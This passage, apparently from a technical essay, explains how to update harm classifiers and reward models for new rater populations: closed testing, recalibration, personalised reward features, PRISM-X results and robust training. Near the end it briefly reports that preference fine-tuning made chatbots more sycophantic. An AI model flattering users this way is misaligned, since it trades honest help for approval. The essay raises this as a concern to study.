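Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a procedure for choosing the smallest sufficient update with yes-or-no outcomes, and Van Calster and colleagues extended it to several classes. It compares log-likelihoods, meaning the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that each model gave to the verdicts people actually reached. If a simpler model is adequate, twice its shortfall from the refitted model follows a chi-squared distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. For two classes, the steps are:

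1. Compare the original model with the refitted one, using q + 1 degrees of freedom. If refitting isn't significantly better, keep the original and stop.
2. Compare the new intercept with refitting, using q degrees of freedom. If refitting isn't significantly better, use the new intercept and stop.
3. Compare the new intercept and slope with refitting, using q − 1 degrees of freedom. If refitting isn't significantly better, use the new intercept and slope. Otherwise, refit.

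Every test uses the same level, such as 5%. The procedure reaches the later tests only if the first one rejects the original model, so an adequate model has at most a 5% chance of being changed. Here is an invented example with five features:

| Update | Log-likelihood | Twice the shortfall | Limit at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −110 | 22 | 12.6 |
| New intercept | −103 | 8 | 11.1 |
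| New intercept and slope | −102 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Refitting | −99 | | |

The first test rejects the original model because 22 is above 12.6. The second doesn't reject the new intercept, so the developer stops there.

The first test can be weak when the model has many coefficients. Suppose refitting only the intercept would raise twice the log-likelihood by 10, which is strong evidence for a single parameter (p = 0.002). In a model with 15 coefficients, refitting the other 14 would add about 14 more by chance, for a total of 24. The limit for 15 degrees of freedom is 25, so the procedure would keep the original model more often than not. A developer who mainly suspects a difference in strictness should test the intercept directly.

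The opposite mistake, updating too far, is likely when each rater supplies many verdicts. Verdicts from the same rater aren't independent, so the test overstates the evidence.

### When recalibration beats refitting

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tried all these options on a model that predicts whether a lung-transplant patient will die within a year. They fitted it to 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it repeatedly on patients from 2010 to 2015. In the quarterly version, they used one quarter's patients for each update, about 456 people with 60 deaths, and tested the updated model on the next quarter's patients.

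The table shows the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). It also shows the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls towards 0 as the predictions become too extreme.

| Strategy | Brier, quarterly updates | Slope, quarterly updates | Brier, two-yearly updates | Slope, two-yearly updates |
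|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.114 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.114 | 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.58 |
| Refitting | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.114 | 0.57 |

Refitting on one quarter's data did no better than leaving the model alone, and its predictions were badly overconfident. It caught up on the Brier score with two years' data, and also when Schnellinger and colleagues updated every quarter but included the previous seven quarters' patients. On the small samples, closed testing did worse than always recalibrating. It updated the model at 12 of 24 opportunities, and five of those updates were refits, each based on about 60 deaths.

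The reason is a trade-off between bias and variance. Updating only the intercept leaves any errors in the other coefficients, which is bias. Refitting every coefficient can remove those errors but fits more of the new sample's noise, which is variance. In large samples, estimating p coefficients from n labels adds roughly p/(2n) to the average penalty on new cases. With 456 patients, that is 0.016 for 15 coefficients and 0.001 for one. If the 14 extra coefficients could lower the penalty by 0.005 at best, refitting would improve predictions only with more than 1,400 patients.

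The transplant data also suited recalibration, because mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second, and a new intercept can correct for a change like that. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier comparisons and found that no method was always best. Recalibration did as well as refitting or better, particularly when the links between features and outcomes were stable. If new raters disagree with the old ones about particular phrases, those links have changed, so I wouldn't expect the transplant result to hold for the new raters once labels are plentiful.

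Bayesian updating, which Tanner and colleagues tested, is a middle course between recalibrating and refitting. It treats the old coefficients as a first guess and adjusts them using new data. A "forgetting factor" of at most 1 controls how much the old estimates count. Suppose an old coefficient is 2.0 with a variance of 0.04, and the new data alone give 1.0 with a variance of 0.08. With no forgetting, the updated coefficient is 1.67. With a factor of 0.5, the old variance doubles to 0.08, the two estimates count equally, and the result is 1.5. In simulations with a new predictor and little data, Bayesian updating ranked patients better than either refitting or not updating. But on real records of COVID-19 deaths, which were rare, no method was best.

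The developer also needs labels to check the update. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) cites a recommendation of at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without, and warns that even larger samples can be imprecise. If 20% of messages are harmful, the developer needs to label about 500 randomly chosen messages to get 100 harmful ones, in addition to those used for the update.

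### What carries over to reward models

A pointwise harm classifier can use all four degrees of update. In a pairwise reward model, a new intercept has no effect, because a constant added to every score cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Adding the intercept to the log-odds that the left-hand reply wins would change the predictions, but it would represent a habit of choosing the left side.

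The slope carries over as the inverse of the temperature T, but a positive slope can't change which reply the model prefers. In the earlier example, the preference for reply a fell from 62% to 41%, so the score difference has to go from +0.49 to −0.36, which would take a slope of −0.74. A negative slope would also reverse the model's preference on every other pair, including pairs where the populations agree.

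So a developer working with pairwise comparisons who finds reversed preferences can't use a light update and has to change something inside the model, though not necessarily everything. A logistic regression on a few features of the replies can correct the old scores, and closed testing still works for it, with one fewer step because there is no intercept. The chi-squared limits are meaningless for a network with billions of parameters, so it is more practical to compare how well each update predicts verdicts from target raters who supplied no training data.

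### Adapting a reward model with few labels

#### Shared features with a small personal part

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, divide a reward model into a large shared part and a small part for each person:

r_h(reply) = w_h · φ(reply).

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the reply, w_h is a list of weights for how much person h cares about each one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. During training, the model learns φ and the weights of every known rater from ordinary pairwise judgements tagged with an anonymous rater ID. For a new person, the developer freezes φ and estimates only w_h, by logistic regression on the differences between the replies' features.

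For example, suppose φ measures directness and warmth. Reply a has directness 0.8 and warmth 0.1, and reply b has 0.2 and 0.9. Someone with weights of 2 and 1 scores them 1.7 and 1.3 and prefers a 60% of the time. Someone with weights of 1 and 2 scores them 1.0 and 2.0 and prefers b 73% of the time. Changing the two weights reverses the preference and would also change how a person ranks replies they have never seen.

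Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices, and it adapted well after 30. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons as examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. Both are 2024 models, so newer ones may do better.

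Another of their comparisons matters more for a developer with old data. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without rater IDs, did no better than not adapting it. Training on pooled judgements had apparently not produced features that could represent the differences between users. A company that throws away rater IDs may therefore lose the cheapest way to adapt its model later.

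Real people have more complicated preferences than users who simply like adverbs. A more realistic test used other reward models as raters, and the method usually matched or beat the baselines with 50 comparisons. But the researchers had removed the examples on which nearly all those models agreed, so the test overrepresents disagreement.

A developer can also fit one set of weights for a whole population. In that case, it is better to ask many people a few questions each than a few people many. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error whose main term, for m raters with n judgements each, is proportional to

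√[(variation within raters / n + variation between raters) / m].

Suppose these variations are 0.20 and 0.05, and the developer can afford 1,000 judgements. The square root is 0.072 with 10 raters, 0.026 with 100 and 0.016 with 1,000. These figures apply to training the shared part or estimating a population's average. Learning what a particular person wants still takes several judgements from that person.

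#### Examples in the prompt

In-context adaptation gives the model a few of the new person's choices along with each question. Sun and colleagues add response times to those choices because a quick choice suggests a strong preference. On simulated people unlike those in the training data, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 69% to 88%. In a second test, which used records of 42 real people choosing between pairs of foods, accuracy for an unfamiliar group rose from 63% to 71% with 16 example choices.

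Response times may be less informative for chatbot replies. People choose between snacks quickly, but someone who spends 40 seconds on two long replies may just be reading them.

#### Reweighting known types of rater

If the target population has familiar rater types in new proportions, the developer needs labels only to estimate those proportions. In the earlier example, a 41% preference for reply a meant that 30% of the population was type 1. With 100 verdicts, the standard error of that 30% estimate is 7 percentage points.

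A second pair of replies can test the explanation. If type 1 prefers reply c to reply d 30% of the time and type 2 does so 80% of the time, the new population should prefer c 65% of the time. If it prefers c only 40% of the time, at least one type's preferences have changed or the population contains a type missing from the source data, and reweighting won't be enough.

### PRISM-X

Most personalisation researchers test their methods on simulated users. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited the PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries returned. Each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with eight billion parameters. The second was the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' pooled preferences. The third was also fine-tuned on those preferences, but with a small component for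 each participant, built by mixing shared components in proportions specific to that person. The fourth was a Llama model whose prompt described the participant.

| | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with ordinary Llama, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

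Pooled training achieved about three quarters of the gain in ratings, and personalising added only 1.5 points. This suggests training on the new population's pooled judgements first and personalising later, if at all. The experiment doesn't test transfer to a new population, though, because the same people supplied the training data and the ratings. The chatbots were also fine-tuned directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

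Part of the gain came from the fine-tuned models' longer replies. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The personal version still had a significant advantage over ordinary Llama after adjustment for length. The version that described people in the prompt did worse mostly because its replies were short.

When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, so an update may last a while, at least for general wishes like these. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate each participant from their profile. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the four chatbots correctly overall but picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it read the participant's real conversations, it picked the favourite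 40% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated raters of this kind therefore can't replace labels from the new population.

### Training for shifts that nobody has measured

A developer who expects new users but has no labels from them can train for a range of possible populations. Distributionally robust training minimises the highest average penalty across all populations within a chosen distance, or radius, of the training data. Suppose a reward model's average penalty is 0.4 on factual questions and 0.7 on moral disputes, and the training data has three factual questions for every dispute. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty on that mix, which is 0.475. If up to 20% of all cases can change type within the radius, the worst mix has 45% disputes and an average penalty of 0.535, which is the figure robust training minimises.

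Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models this way and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs with known winners:

| Radius | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
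| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

A small radius improved results on reasoning and worsened them on difficult chat, and the overall gain was about the size of the sampling error. With the largest radius, the model did no better than guessing, because a model trained to handle every possible population can learn very little from the one in its training data.

To make a reward model robust to changed preferences, Jian and Yang let an opponent flip up to a fraction ρ of the verdicts on each pair. For a pair with one recorded winner, the best score difference is then log[(1 − ρ)/ρ], or 0 if ρ is at least one half. With ρ = 0.1, the model should be 90% sure of the winner, and with ρ = 0.3 only 70% sure. It never prefers the loser. This method protects against overconfidence, but it can't teach the model what the new people want, because the training data doesn't show in which direction their preferences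 differ.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, trained small models on artificial preferences for text expressing mostly fear, then tested them as the preferences moved towards anger. Ordinary training was best when the preferences stayed close to those in training, but two robust methods were better after a large move. Xu and colleagues also prove a weaker error bound for their robust methods. It shrinks with the amount of data n as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary training, so halving it takes 16 times as much data rather than four times as much. They don't know whether a better analysis would close that gap.

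Jian and Yang set separate radii for group shares, prompts and preferences, and tested the result on simulated shifts. The table shows the percentage of preferences that models based on a small Qwen model got right, with the worst-served group's figure in brackets. WDPO is one of Xu and colleagues' methods.

| | No shift | Preferences shifted | All three shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.9 (77.8) | 82.9 (78.2) | 82.6 (76.4) |
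| WDPO | 84.9 (84.1) | 84.0 (81.5) | 84.2 (78.8) |
| Three-part method | 87.0 (85.1) | 85.4 (82.3) | 85.3 (79.9) |

WDPO lost two points without a shift and gained one or two with one. The three-part method lost nothing here. But when the researchers repeated the test with a small Llama model, WDPO had lower average accuracy than ordinary training in every setting, with or without a shift. I'd use robust training with a small radius while waiting for labels, and compare it with ordinary training before relying on it.

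### From diagnosis to action

The table puts the diagnoses together with their remedies. The numbers of labels are rough guides.

| Diagnosis | Action | New judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | Correct the odds or threshold of a pointwise model. Reweight a pairwise model's training data by situation. | About 50 to 100, to confirm |
| Different items, same verdicts | Keep the probabilities. Label more of the items that used to be rare. | From either population |
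| Same rater types, new shares | Reweight old judgements by type. | About 100 per pair, on a few pairs |
| New raters stricter or more lenient about everything | Fit a new intercept in a pointwise model. Leave a pairwise model alone. | At least 100 of each verdict |
| Same order, weaker or stronger preferences | Fit a new slope or temperature. | A few hundred |
| Disagreement about particular situations or phrases | Refit a small part, such as the population's weights on shared features. | Dozens to hundreds on the disputed items |
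| Disagreement about the order of many items | Retrain, starting from the old model. | Thousands |
| New proportions and changed values | Update the verdicts within each situation, then apply the new shares. | Enough in every situation |
| Undecided | Don't apply the prior-shift correction. Have both populations judge the items on which the explanations differ most. | About 100 items to begin with |
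| Different instructions, bad translation or missing context | Fix the data and measure again. | A new sample |

In the mixed case, it is easy to make the same correction twice. Populations A and B both approve 90% of replies to factual cases, so a model trained in A needs no update for those. For value-laden cases, where approval is 50% in A and 30% in B, it needs a new intercept of log(0.3/0.7) − log(0.5/0.5) = −0.85. With half the cases of each kind, it then predicts 60% approval in B, which is correct. If the developer had instead fitted one intercept to a random sample of B's verdicts, that intercept would already include part of the change in proportions, and adding a prior-shift correction would count that part again.

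The result may also remain undecided after a fair number of labels, for example if the estimated change in the intercept is −0.2 with an interval from −0.5 to 0.1. The developer can then use Bayesian updating, which moves the model part of the way toward the new estimate, and further as more labels arrive. Until the result is clear, human reviewers can handle the messages that would fall on different sides of the threshold depending on which explanation is right.

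### Whether to follow the new values

A likelihood-ratio test handles a community's taste for shorter replies and its tolerance of death threats in the same way, because both are differences in verdicts that a refitted model would predict better. Collecting more labels cannot settle whether the model *should* adopt those differences.

The argument for adopting the new population's values is that these are the people the model will affect. The source raters had no special authority, since a company hired them because they were available. If they found blunt answers helpful, that doesn't justify giving blunt answers in a country where people find them rude. Refusing to update is also a choice of values, and the people it affects had no say in it.

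The main objection is that raters aren't the only people affected. Suppose 80% of a community's raters tolerate a slur, and the other 20% are the people it is aimed at. A model retrained on the majority's ratings will stop protecting the people who most need it. Someone who takes this seriously will want limits that no population's ratings can move, at least for threats, harassment and danger to third parties. But the company will probably set those limits, and its idea of a universal standard may closely resemble the values of its original raters.

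Another objection is that people's ratings may not match what they would want on reflection. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning on preferences made the chatbots more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rated replies with these traits higher. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term consequences, which ratings from a single session can't measure. A developer could ask for judgements after a delay, or ask people which kind of chatbot they would like to have used for a year. Overruling their choices for their own good is harder to defend, because the developer may be wrong about what is good for them.

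Personalisation avoids some of these conflicts. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% unhappy, and alternating leaves everybody unhappy about half the time, but a model that adapts to each user can satisfy nearly all of them. Personalisation works for tone and length, but not for moderating a shared chat, where the moderator must either remove a message or leave it up for everyone. It is also a bad way to decide whether a medicine is safe.
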